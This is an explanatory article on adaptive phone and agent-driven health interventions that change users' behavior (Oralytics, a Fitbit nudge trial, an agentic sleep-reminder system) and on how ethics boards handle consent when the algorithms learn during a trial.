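# Consent and oversight for AI systems that run closed-loop behavioral interventions on their users

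## What is a closed-loop behavioral intervention?

A closed-loop behavioral intervention is a system that measures a person's behavior, acts to change it, measures the response and uses that response to choose its next action. Health researchers have built such systems for more than a decade, mostly as phone apps that help people move more, sleep better, drink less or give up smoking. The second measurement closes the loop. An alarm clock lacks it, so it rings at the same time every morning whether or not the person got up the day before.

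*Earinter* (Fang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop that runs during a meal. A sensor in a pair of ordinary wireless earbuds picks up the vibrations of chewing, and a phone uses them to estimate how many times the wearer chews before each swallow. When the count indicates fast eating, an audio prompt encourages a slower pace. The sensor keeps tracking the wearer's chewing whether or not they respond, and the new rhythm determines whether another prompt follows, subject to a cooldown interval that keeps prompts from piling up. Over a 13-day field study, 14 people chewed more per swallow and ate more slowly.

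Earinter's designers set its prompting policy in advance. Other systems revise their rules as they run, using learning algorithms or an agent built on a large language model. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026) describes a growing reliance on AI to design such rules.

### The six elements

Health researchers call a closed-loop behavioral intervention a just-in-time adaptive intervention, or JITAI, when it uses a person's changing state and context to decide when and how to give support. Nahum-Shani, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, set out the vocabulary the field still uses and illustrated it with existing apps. FOCUS, for people with schizophrenia, asks users about things such as medication, mood and sleep, and suggests ways of coping when the answers indicate a problem. ACHESS, for people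 recovering from alcoholism, tracks the phone's location and sends an alert when users come near a bar they listed in advance. SitCoach tracks an office worker's time at the computer and sends a message suggesting movement after 30 minutes without a break, unless it has already sent one in the last two hours.

The apps differ, but they share six elements. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each with a program for people who want to quit smoking.

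| Element | What it is | In the smoking program |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |
| Proximal outcome | The short-term effect that should lead toward the goal | Use of a self-control strategy in the past hour |
| Intervention options | The actions open to the system, including doing nothing | Suggest an easy strategy, suggest a more demanding one, or send nothing |
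| Tailoring variables | The information about the person that the system uses to choose | The stress level that the person reports |
| Decision points | The moments at which the system must choose | Every two hours while the person is awake |
| Decision rule | The rule that links tailoring variables to options | If stress is high, suggest a strategy; otherwise send nothing |

A system makes more choices about its user than the user sees, because doing nothing counts as an option. Someone who hears from the smoking program once in a day may have passed half a dozen decision points.

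Improving the proximal outcome also doesn't always improve the distal one. A JITAI adapts to the proximal outcome, which it can measure within the hour, on the hypothesis that improving it will improve the distal outcome. But a smoker can do every mindfulness exercise and keep smoking. The definitions also don't require the distal outcome to be the user's own goal. In *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues (2026) describe a Swiss trial whose distal outcome is a well-filled data set, with more than 75% of meals photographed. They acknowledge that in such research the behavior serves data collection rather than the participants' health, and that participants may see little value in it.

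### When to act and when to hold back

Nahum-Shani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moment worth acting on. In a state of vulnerability, a person is temporarily prone to a bad outcome or an unwanted habit. In a state of opportunity, the person is unusually open to a good change. Receptivity is distinct from both states and refers to the person's momentary ability and willingness to take in and use support. For example, a recovering drinker near a familiar bar may be vulnerable but also driving, so an alert would be useless or even harmful.

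Designers check for receptivity in different ways. The smoking trial that Zhang and colleagues discuss sent no prompts while a participant was driving or had switched the phone to privacy mode. The conversational agent in *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (2025), a study of older adults with cognitive decline, asked users questions and suggested an activity, such as a 30-minute walk, only after their answers showed both a need and a willingness. Many designers leave the step out. Van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) examined the elements of five mental-health JITAIs in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* and listed a receptivity check for only one.

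Interventions also place a burden on users, meaning the time and effort they demand, and can cause intervention fatigue, the weariness that comes with taking part. Both are reasons to limit prompts, which explains SitCoach's two-hour gap and Earinter's cooldown. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sent at most two prompts a day to people who were looking for a psychotherapist. It sent 377 prompts over the study, and the cap blocked another 76.

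### The micro-randomized trial

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers assign each person once, to the program or to a comparison group, and compare the groups afterwards. They learn little from this about whether a particular prompt helped when it arrived. A micro-randomized trial randomizes each participant again at every decision point, so the same person sometimes gets the prompt and sometimes does not, and researchers compare what happens next. The Swiss meal-logging trial randomized each person 84 times in four weeks.

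*Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* (Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a simple version. Each day, each of 81 workers had a 50% chance of receiving a message about their own recent sleep. People slept up to 40 minutes longer after the messages. Because the messages were sent at random, the researchers could attribute the extra sleep to them. If the app had messaged only people who had just slept badly, some of them would have slept longer the next night anyway.

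Researchers use the design to learn which option works in which circumstances, so that they can improve the intervention. They still need an ordinary trial to show that the finished program works better than no program.

### Who decides that help is needed

*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) distinguishes "pull" support, which a person asks for, from "push" support, which a program initiates. Nahum-Shani and colleagues make much the same distinction between participant-determined support, where the user chooses the timing and type of help, and intervention-determined adaptation, where the system chooses. Just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) are system-led, although some designers combine the two approaches. For example, one gambling app that Dowling and colleagues describe offers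 exercises for managing cravings both on demand and in response to its own surveys.

Nahum-Shani and colleagues argue for leaving the choice to the system because people often fail to notice when they need help. They cite research on impaired insight in drug addiction and on how alcohol affects people's ability to monitor their own performance, which are about the most favorable cases for this argument. Other work offers some support. Fang and colleagues point to findings that people seldom notice when they start eating faster, and in *The perceived utility and scope of ecological momentary assessment and interventions* (2026) people who self-injure describe going abruptly from low to high risk without detecting the state in between. Takeuchi and colleagues suggest only that people may misjudge their own sleep. The argument is weaker for sitting, because an office worker can tell that she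 is sitting down even if she has lost track of how long.

Elmer and colleagues came close to testing the premise. Their 25 participants filled in six short surveys a day, and each time the app picked one of four policies at random. Under one policy, it sent nothing. Under the other three, it prompted the person to seek company or advice if a distress score passed a fixed cutoff, if a score was unusually high for that person, or if the person said yes when asked whether talking to someone would help right now. Participants rated the prompts that followed a "yes" as better timed than the others and acted on 43% of them, compared with 22% and 23% for the two distress triggers. But only 46 of the 377 prompts followed a "yes".

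That gap may mean that the distress scores set off many prompts nobody needed, or that people in distress often failed to see that company would help. The ratings cannot settle the question, because they come from the same people whose self-knowledge is in doubt, and someone who has just said yes to help will naturally find it timely. The "yes" trigger was also only partly participant-determined, because the app still chose when to ask.

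According to *Creating a Basic Ethical Framework for Digital Lifestyle Interventions* (2025), informed consent requires that a person receive information about the intervention, fully understand what they are agreeing to, and decide voluntarily, free from coercion, manipulation and undue influence. In research, the person may also withdraw later. Takeuchi and colleagues, for example, mailed their participants a withdrawal form with the consent form.

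If the premise is right and a person cannot tell when she is vulnerable, she is also badly placed to judge at that moment whether she needs the intervention. She has to agree earlier, when she is calmer, and her agreement has to cover moments that nobody can yet describe to her. Afterwards she cannot easily check whether the system chose well, because its designers assumed that it would assess her state better than she could. If she objects to a prompt, a designer who accepts the premise may even attribute her objection to the lack of insight that the system is meant to remedy.

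The apps differ in how much their triggers depend on what the user has told them. An ACHESS user named the bar herself, so she receives an alert she asked for beforehand. FOCUS responds to answers the user has just given, while SitCoach responds to a count of minutes that the user doesn't report and probably doesn't keep. In *Exploring perspectives on digital smoking cessation just-in-time adaptive interventions* (2025), smokers and counselors in focus groups agreed strongly that such a program should support an attempt to quit and not control it, which fits ACHESS better than SitCoach. If people miss the moment when an intervention would help, that is a reason for a system to choose the moment, but not necessarily a reason to keep quiet about the choice.

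### Four levels of adjustment

What a person consents to also depends on how much of the system can change after she agrees. The system might change which option it chooses under a fixed rule, the rule itself, the options or data the rule may use, or the goal. A bedtime-reminder system could change in all four ways. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes one built from Home Assistant, an open-source program for running household devices, and Claude Code, an AI agent that reviews the last 30 days of the user's data every day. The first author was the only participant in a one-week trial in August 2026, which tested whether the parts worked together but not whether the system improved sleep.

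First, the option a system chooses can change while its rule stays the same. For example, the rule might be to send a reminder at 10:30 p.m. if the television is on. The user gets a reminder on Monday, when the television is on, but not on Tuesday, when it is off.

The agent can also change the rule by rewording a reminder, changing the conditions for sending it, deleting it or writing a new one. In eight runs it made one such change. It found that days with fewer steps tended to go with shorter sleep, and it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk. Its instructions allowed at most three reminders a day, but no more than one was ever active, so the trial shows little about how well an agent follows a written limit of that kind.

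A wider change alters the options and data themselves. A plain-text file, which a user or researcher can edit, specifies which sensors the agent consults and what kinds of action it may take. Rezaee and Boccagno mention spoken reminders from smart speakers and changes in lamp brightness as possible additions. A lamp that dims at ten differs from a notification, if only because the user may not realize it is an intervention. Whether a change counts as a new rule or a new option depends on how broadly someone first described the options. The afternoon walk is a new rule for a user who agreed to "reminders that help you sleep", but a new option for one who agreed to bedtime reminders.

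The last component is the user's personal sleep goal, which they typed in during setup. The agent evaluates each reminder against this goal, but researchers can also change the goal by editing the same text file. If someone replaced "sleep seven hours" with "fill in the morning survey", the agent would continue to keep, drop and rewrite reminders, but it would evaluate them against the new goal. Any one reminder might still read like sensible advice about going to bed.

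## How does the system decide what to do to a user?

Most just-in-time adaptive interventions follow a rule that researchers wrote before the first user signed up. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (Fiedler, Bergmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies, most of them on systems that try to get adults to move more, and found that the typical rule has a single if-then condition. One system sends a prompt after 20 minutes of sitting, another when the wearer has taken fewer than 100 steps in an hour. In 11 of the studies, the system decided every minute whether to send a prompt, which comes to 960 decisions over a 16-hour day. The user notices only the few that end in a prompt.

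A fixed rule has the advantage that it doesn't change. A user who knows about the 20-minute threshold can work out why her phone buzzed and prevent the next prompt by standing up. But designers seldom tell users about the rule. Fiedler and colleagues found only one study, of 16 college students, in which the prompt explained why it had appeared. Even in that study, the students did not consider 43% of the messages well timed.

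Fixed rules can also become outdated when a user's circumstances change. Rezaee and Boccagno, who built the sleep agent described earlier, point out that a new work schedule can leave a bedtime reminder badly timed. Researchers then have to notice the problem and rewrite the rule by hand for each user. A few of the reviewed systems learned their rules from data instead, but the review contains no evidence that they worked better, and most of the successful interventions used a simple time threshold. With so few learning systems, and only four of the 45 studies rated strong in quality, we can't tell from the review whether learning is worth the extra effort.

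### Oralytics, step by step

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth and learns when prompting is worthwhile. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each person used an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, at times tied to the person's usual morning and evening brushing, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

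The Oralytics algorithm used reinforcement learning, which means it learned which actions earn the most reward from the results of its own actions. Its designers had to decide what information it would use, what would count as reward, how often it would update its estimates, and how it would use those estimates to choose an action. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each of these decisions.

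The algorithm based each choice on only four inputs: the time of day (morning or evening), a weighted average of the person's brushing over the past week, a similar average of how often they had received prompts, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It had no data on illness, mood or work. The designers kept the list short because 140 noisy observations per person cannot support a more detailed model.

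The reward was R = Q − C. Q measured the quality of the next brushing as the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that the algorithm was not rewarded for overlong brushing. C was a penalty for prompting, and it was zero whenever the algorithm sent nothing. A prompt incurred one penalty if the person had recently received prompts at more than about 80% of decision points. It incurred another if the person had recently received them at more than about 50% and already brushed well, which the team defined as a weekly average above 111 seconds.

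Suppose each penalty is 100 seconds, the value the team used to compare candidate algorithms before tuning the final values. A woman who brushes well has recently received prompts at 60% of her decision points. She gets another and brushes for 120 seconds, so the algorithm subtracts 100 and records a reward of 20. If she had brushed for the same time without that prompt, the reward would have been 120.

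Oralytics needed the cost term C because it used a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that weighs only the immediate result of each choice. The team believed that a prompt could help but not hurt at the moment it arrived. Without C, the algorithm would therefore have no basis for withholding one, even if people learned to ignore prompts by the third week. C stands in for that later harm, and Trella and colleagues describe it as a crude proxy. Thresholds triggered it, not participants' reports of feeling burdened. Experts chose those thresholds, partly from an earlier study's data, and the team tuned the size of the penalties in simulations.

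The team's beliefs also shaped the algorithm's starting estimates. In a pilot with nine people, prompts appeared to reduce brushing among those who had not opened the app the day before. The team considered this scientifically implausible and set the starting estimate for that effect to zero. They may well have been right, since the figure from such a small pilot was very noisy. But they kept another pilot estimate, that a prompt added about 53 seconds more brushing for people who had opened the app than for people who had not. With the effect for the second group set to zero, the starting estimate for people who had opened the app became a gain of about 53 seconds per prompt, although the pilot averages put their gain close to zero.

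Every Sunday at 4:04 a.m. the algorithm revised these estimates. Its model treats the reward as a baseline that depends on the person's context, plus an extra amount if she receives a prompt, plus noise. The extra amount is the estimated benefit of prompting, and it too depends on context. To revise it, the algorithm combines the old estimate with the new data and gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

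new estimate = (old estimate ÷ old SE² + data estimate ÷ data SE²) ÷ (1 ÷ old SE² + 1 ÷ data SE²)

Here SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is. The real calculation does this for all the context variables together.

The algorithm pooled all participants' data into a single model. Two participants in the same context therefore had the same chance of a prompt, and one person's prompts could become more frequent on a Sunday because of how other participants had brushed that week. The team considered learning a separate rule for each participant, but each person provided too little data. When the team later simulated the trial both ways, the average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the pooled model and 69.4 with individual ones.

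### From an estimate to a probability

A learning algorithm that always chose the option that currently looked best would stop collecting data on the others. Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far.

In an example with invented numbers, the estimated benefit of a prompt is 5 more seconds of brushing, with a standard error of 5, for people who have brushed poorly and are now in the evening window. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, 84% of the curve lies above zero, so plain Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability 0.84. The next week's data alone give an estimated loss of about 6 seconds, with a standard error of 6.7. Combining the two estimates by the formula above gives an estimated benefit of 1 second, with a standard error of 4. Now 60% of the curve lies above zero, so the probability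 of a prompt falls to 0.60.

The estimated benefit has dropped by four-fifths, but the person still receives a prompt more than half the time. Plain Thompson sampling sends a prompt with a probability equal to the estimated chance that it helps, so the size of the benefit matters only through its effect on that chance. An estimate of 1 second with a standard error of 1 second would bring the probability of a prompt back to 0.84.

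Oralytics used a smoother version. Instead of counting every positive benefit as a reason to prompt and every negative one as a reason not to, it passed each possible benefit x through an S-shaped curve:

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−0.515x))

The curve gives 0.30 for a benefit of zero, 0.63 for 5 seconds, and 0.78 for 10 seconds. (The paper's text prints the constant as 3, but only 5, the value in its figure, produces the 0.30 reported for zero benefit.) The algorithm then averaged the curve over its uncertainty about x.

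| Toy estimate | Plain Thompson sampling | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, standard error 5 | 0.84 | about 0.57 |
| 1 second, standard error 4 | 0.60 | about 0.41 |

The curve never goes below 0.2 or above 0.8. The smoothing makes the probabilities more stable, so that a repeat of the trial would produce similar ones, and the limits keep enough randomness in the data for researchers to analyze afterwards. Because of the lower limit, a participant for whom prompts are useless still has at least a 20% chance of receiving one at each decision point. The last step is a weighted coin toss, so the same person in the same context may get a prompt on Tuesday and none on Wednesday by chance.

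The phone collected the decision only when the participant opened the app. To cover gaps, the software made a schedule each morning for the rest of the trial. The schedule used current data for that day, older data for the next two weeks, and a fixed 0.5 probability of a prompt after that. Across the trial, participants received prompts in about a third of the half-day windows, so someone who stopped opening the app would have moved onto a schedule with more prompts than average after two weeks. However, staff texted people after five days to bring them back.

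Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned real effects in 16 contexts. For each context, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect there, then compared the simulated estimates with those from the actual trial. Prompts appeared to help in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. They did not appear to help in the morning for people who had brushed nearly well enough and opened the app, although the algorithm's starting estimate was that a prompt would add 53 seconds of brushing. A third pattern, which favored prompting poor brushers in the morning, looked just as convincing during the trial but was probably chance. The algorithm could not distinguish the real patterns from the chance one, and it used all three to set people's probabilities of being prompted.

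### Learning when instead of whether

Oralytics learned whether to send a prompt, but it timed prompts by when participants said at enrollment that they usually brushed. It kept to those times for all 70 days. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later examined data from 69 participants. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day windows that contained both a prompt and a brushing, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. Some people's routines had drifted over the weeks, and others had brushed far from their stated times from the start.

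In the follow-up, a randomized trial that began around the turn of 2026, the system learns when to send prompts instead of whether to send them. It sends each possible prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5, so participants in the treatment group get one a day on average. A separate model for each person predicts when they will next brush and how uncertain that prediction is, and the system schedules the prompt earlier when the uncertainty is larger. If the predicted time is 8:00 and the uncertainty is 45 minutes, it might aim for 7:15.

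By April 20, 2026, 20 participants had completed the study. Gullapalli and colleagues found that the learned times fell within the three hours before a brushing for 59% of brushings, while the times the same people had stated would have done so for 49%. For people with very irregular routines, the earlier data suggest that learned times may help little or even do worse. These early results also don't show whether better timing leads anyone to brush better.

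The full trial, according to a listing published by Veeva, will recruit 230 adults and compare the app's coaching with ordinary instruction in oral hygiene. The listing mentions reinforcement learning algorithms that respond to each participant's brushing. In the system that Gullapalli and colleagues describe, a participant's brushing affects when her prompts arrive but not how many she gets.

### A trial with 13,463 Fitbit users

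None of the Oralytics results so far compare a learned rule with a simpler one in real users. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial from 2024 that made this comparison. Most of the team worked at Google, which runs the Fitbit app, and they recruited through a card on the app's step-count page. They enrolled 13,463 American adults who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day, paid them nothing, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups for 60 days.

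Three of the groups received one nudge a day from the same library of about 155 messages. Each nudge had one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. In the random group, the app picked the theme and time at random. In the fixed group, the app weighted its random draw by participants' answers to an initial survey, so someone who reported trouble planning got more nudges about planning. In the learned group, an algorithm predicted which of the twelve combinations of theme and time would produce the most steps. Unlike Oralytics, the Fitbit algorithm could not choose to send nothing.

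Its reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after a nudge. If a person usually walks 5,000 steps and walks 5,500 after the nudge, the reward is 0.10. The reward had no term for burden. The algorithm made its choices overnight and, like Oralytics, retrained once a week on pooled data.

Lee and colleagues do not make clear how often the app followed the algorithm's advice. They write that it picked a random nudge with probability ε and the recommended one otherwise, and that ε was 0.7 or 0.8, so 70–80% of the nudges in the learned group would have been random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which implies that only 20–30% were random.

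| Group | Steps per day before the trial | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no study nudges) | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learned | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

People in every group walked more, including those who got no study nudges. The team estimated by regression that the learned group gained 296 more steps a day than the control group in the first month, and 218 more than the random group. In the second month, those differences shrank to 210 and 147.

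The team had chosen four main comparisons in advance, all for the second month: random against control, fixed against random, learned against random, and learned against fixed. None was statistically significant. The learned group's lead over the control group was significant, but it wasn't one of the four. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the learned nudges got people walking a little more for a month, but weak evidence that learning still beat choosing nudges at random by the end.

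Missing data weaken the evidence further. Of those enrolled, 1,522 (11.3%) withdrew, and the rate was highest in the control group, at 13.5%. Another 1,511 had too few days of step data. The main analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper prints 68%). It includes 59% of the learned group and 55% of the control group. If the people who lost interest walked less, the averages describe the more willing users.

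Lee and colleagues suggest that one reason the effect faded is that the algorithm optimized a reward that measured only the next 24 hours. A nudge that got someone to take an extra walk today but made her ignore nudges next week would have counted as a success. The cost term in Oralytics's reward was meant to address this problem, but nobody has tested the two rewards against each other.

Users could rate each nudge with a thumb up or down. The algorithm received those ratings, but they were not among its most important inputs. The most influential were the person's step pattern before the trial, body weight and age. A user who gave a message a thumbs-down might reasonably have expected to see fewer like it.

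The fixed rule relied on what people said about themselves, and it did no better than chance. People who reported that their surroundings made exercise hard received more nudges about their surroundings, and users rated that theme lowest. Some commented that the messages assumed sidewalks or stairs that weren't there.

In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learned group favorably rated how well the nudges suited them, compared with 27% in the random group. So did 11% of the control group, who had received no nudges. Participants did not know which group they were in, and someone who saw one message a day could hardly have told whether an algorithm or a random draw had picked it.

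### An agent that writes the reminders

Oralytics and the Fitbit algorithm adjust numbers within a rule whose form people have fixed, but the agent in Rezaee and Boccagno's sleep system, Claude Code, writes the rules. Each day it reviews sleep, steps, phone and television use, and bedtime routines, and it may decide to leave every reminder as it is.

Each reminder is a short if-then rule written in code, with a trigger, optional conditions and an action, such as a phone notification at a certain hour. The language model writes the rule about once a day, and once the agent has saved it, the household program Home Assistant runs it without further help. A user could read this code more easily than the weights in Oralytics, but she could not easily predict what the model will write the next day.

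In its first three runs, the agent found no clear pattern or too little data and changed nothing. In the fourth, it checked that no similar reminder existed and added the afternoon walk reminder. In the last four, it kept that reminder on the grounds that too little time had passed to judge it.

This caution is commendable, but the system based its decision on weaker evidence than a trial would provide. Oralytics sometimes withheld prompts at random, so it could compare outcomes with and without them. The sleep agent had only a correlation between steps and sleep, from one person's month. A stressful day at a desk might reduce both, in which case a walk would not fix the stress or the sleep. The reminder was still a sensible guess, because research links regular exercise with better sleep. But if the user sleeps longer in September, she will not be able to tell from the agent's data whether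 the walks were the cause.

Rezaee and Boccagno caution that the agent could act on weak patterns or send reminders at bad times, and they propose comparing its choices with fixed reminders and with no reminders.

### What each system can change

The four levels of adjustment set out earlier separate these systems more clearly than the word "adaptive" does, since all of them are adaptive.

| System | Option chosen | Decision rule | Options and data | Goal |
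|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single if-then rule | Varies with the user's behavior | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Oralytics, 2023–24 | Prompt or nothing, twice a day | Algorithm revises it weekly | Fixed | Fixed as a reward formula |
| Oralytics, 2026 trial | Even chance of a prompt, at a varying hour | Model revises the timing for each person | Fixed | Fixed |
| Fitbit, learned group | One of 12 kinds of nudge a day | Algorithm revises it weekly | Fixed | Fixed as a reward formula |
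| Sleep agent | Reminder or nothing, by the current rules | Agent may rewrite it daily | Agent composes new reminders; people list the data and kinds of action | User states it in words; people can edit it |

In the learning systems, only the first two levels change. A participant in Oralytics could not know how likely she would be to get a prompt next month, but she could know that the probability would be between 0.2 and 0.8, that the prompt would be about her teeth, and that the algorithm's objective would stay the same. People either wrote each message in advance or approved it.

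The sleep agent's possible actions are harder to state beforehand because it writes new text. Its limit of three reminders a day is also an instruction that the agent reads and checks for itself, whereas Oralytics's formula cannot produce a probability above 0.8.

People set the goal in all of these systems, but a goal written in words leaves more to interpretation than a formula such as "seconds of brushing minus a penalty for prompting." "Sleep better" might mean longer sleep, an earlier bedtime or fewer interruptions, and an agent could shift from one reading to another without anyone editing the goal.

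### Language models that write or veto messages

Designers can also limit a language model to drafting messages instead of having it write the rules, as the Fitbit team did. Behavioral scientists wrote about 20 nudges for each theme, language models added another 5 to 10, and experts checked these before any user saw them. The learning algorithm then chose a theme, and the app picked a message from it at random. The trial did not compare the machine-written messages with the others, so its step counts don't show whether language models write better or worse nudges than behavioral scientists.

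Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, use a language model as a filter. They start from the problem that learning algorithms work with narrow information about each user. An exercise app that tracks only location, weather and recent steps will keep suggesting walks to someone with a sprained ankle. Measuring everything that might matter would take far more data than a trial can collect, so they let users describe their condition in their own words, for example by answering a question each morning.

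A Thompson sampling algorithm proposes either a message or silence. If it proposes a message, a language model reads the user's latest description of her state, and the system sends the message only if the model judges that it fits. The model can't write its own messages or send one when the algorithm proposes silence, so researchers keep control of the content and the model can only reduce the number of messages sent.

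So far Karine and Marlin have tested this only in simulation, with a second language model writing the users' morning reports. The filter raised simulated step counts when users had periods when they couldn't walk. Real users may give vaguer reports than simulated ones or stop answering.

The simulated reports include "I twisted my ankle" and "I can't find my shoes", but also "I do not want to walk". The simulation classifies all three as being unable to walk, so the right response to each is to send no message. Another designer could treat reluctance as a sign that a person needs encouragement, and the same language model would follow that instruction too. A user who typed "I do not want to walk" could not tell which kind of system she was using.

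The learning algorithm also isn't told that a veto was because of the user's ankle. It records only that it sent nothing and the steps the user took afterward. It may propose the same walk the next day, and the language model would have to stop it again.

These systems send messages without the user having to ask for them. Consumer products already do this. The Fitbit app automatically reminds users to move and congratulates them on activity, and the trial added its nudges to these messages. The sleep system uses a general-purpose agent that starts by itself every day and may change the instructions the user receives on her phone. Rezaee and Boccagno write that other language-model agents could replace Claude Code, and that the design could extend to medication routines, stress and diet. People can already install the parts at home, without a research team to define a reward or randomize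 the prompts.

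## How do research trials handle consent and monitoring?

Researchers usually need approval from an ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board) before they can test one of these systems on people. The board reads the consent form and the protocol, the written plan for the study. But if the system learns during the trial, neither the board nor a participant signing the form can read the rule that will apply to that participant in week six, because the algorithm hasn't learned it yet.

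US regulations also require researchers to get the board's approval before they change an approved study, unless they must act immediately to protect participants from a hazard. Oralytics revised its estimates every Sunday for about ten months. If each revision had counted as a change to the study, the board would have had to approve about 40 changes. Researchers can avoid this by writing the learning procedure into the protocol, including the data the algorithm may use, the reward, the update schedule and the limits on its choices. A Sunday revision is then part of the approved plan, but a new reward formula would still need the board's approval.

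### What the Common Rule allows

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Companies that test their own products with their own money usually fall outside it. According to the *Informed Consent FAQs* from the US Department of Health and Human Services, an investigator must obtain informed consent unless the research is exempt or either the institutional review board or the department waives the requirement.

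The consent form must describe the study's procedures, identify any that are experimental, and state the foreseeable risks. Researchers must also give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Where appropriate, they must promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. That promise is the closest the rule comes to requiring re-consent, which means asking for consent again because what the person agreed to has changed. A new estimate of when prompts work would hardly count as such a finding, so a participant would not normally hear about it.

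The rule also allows a looser form of agreement called broad consent, but only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable private information and biological samples (Code of Federal Regulations, *General requirements for informed consent*, 2019). Researchers can't use it to get agreement to whatever prompts an algorithm may later choose.

A board can waive consent, or approve a consent process that omits or alters some of the usual elements, if the study meets five conditions:

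- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If it uses identifiable private information or samples, researchers could not practicably carry it out with unidentifiable ones.
- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

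California State University San Marcos's *Waiver Regulations* page reproduces the older version of the rule, which had all of these conditions except the one on identifiable data.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Prompts about brushing or meals will usually pass that test, so researchers who want to withhold details mainly have to argue that the study would not work if participants knew them. A board can use the condition about information afterwards to ask that participants eventually learn what the algorithm did, but the words "whenever appropriate" give it wide discretion not to.

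Oddly, the rule lets a board drop the requirement to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know when it waives consent entirely, but not when it approves an altered consent process.

Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect or to offend or embarrass participants. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand, researchers may collect information only through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording, and the study must meet one of three privacy conditions. Oralytics would fit this exemption poorly, because it ran for 70 days per person and took its data from toothbrush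 sensors.

The exemption's rule on deception is a more useful model. The exemption covers a study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes only if they agree beforehand to be misled about these things or kept unaware of them.

Learning systems can also be hard to classify outside the United States, where review boards work under other laws. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, Nguyen and Lipman, 2025) describes an exercise app for university students in which an algorithm sets the difficulty of workouts. One of the three groups cannot choose a different level. An ethics committee at the University of Concepción in Chile reviewed the study, but under institutional guidelines it did not count as a clinical trial because an algorithm, rather than a fixed scheme, controls what participants get in each round. The algorithm's control makes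 the app harder to oversee, but it also kept the study out of a category that normally carries extra duties.

Fuchs and colleagues registered the randomized reminders in their Swiss meal-logging trial in April 2026, more than four months after the study began. The trial is part of a larger observational study, and they did not realize at first that the reminders needed a separate registration. They had, however, put their analysis code in a public repository before collecting any data.

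### Consent to a range of treatment

Participants in the Swiss trial give written consent and know that they may receive different types of reminder. The researchers don't tell them which type they are getting, to avoid influencing their behavior. Each time a reminder is due, the app picks one of three types at random and then one of 15 messages of that type. One type cites the share of meals the person has logged so far, another is neutral, and the third stresses money the person could lose, as in "Your daily cash reward disappears if you don't act."

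The trial hides fairly little from participants, since they can read the messages and may well notice the types. But they agree to "different types of reminders" without having seen the messages, and have probably not considered that some might be untrue. Participants earn the daily reward of 3.60 Swiss francs by logging at least two meals, and the app ignores their earlier logs when it picks a reminder type. A woman who has logged breakfast and lunch could therefore receive the cash warning at dinner, when she has already earned the money. The sum is small and the error is unlikely to hurt anyone.

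Researchers in Jerusalem asked patients to agree to limits on how an app could vary their medication times. *A feasibility open-label clinical trial utilizing second-generation artificial intelligence* (Lehmann, Azmanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included five people with Parkinson's disease who took levodopa, the main drug for its movement symptoms. Each patient's plan set a window for each dose, such as 7 to 9 a.m., and the app picked a random time within it. The researchers hoped that varied timing would help the drug keep working, but a trial with five patients and no comparison group cannot show whether it did.

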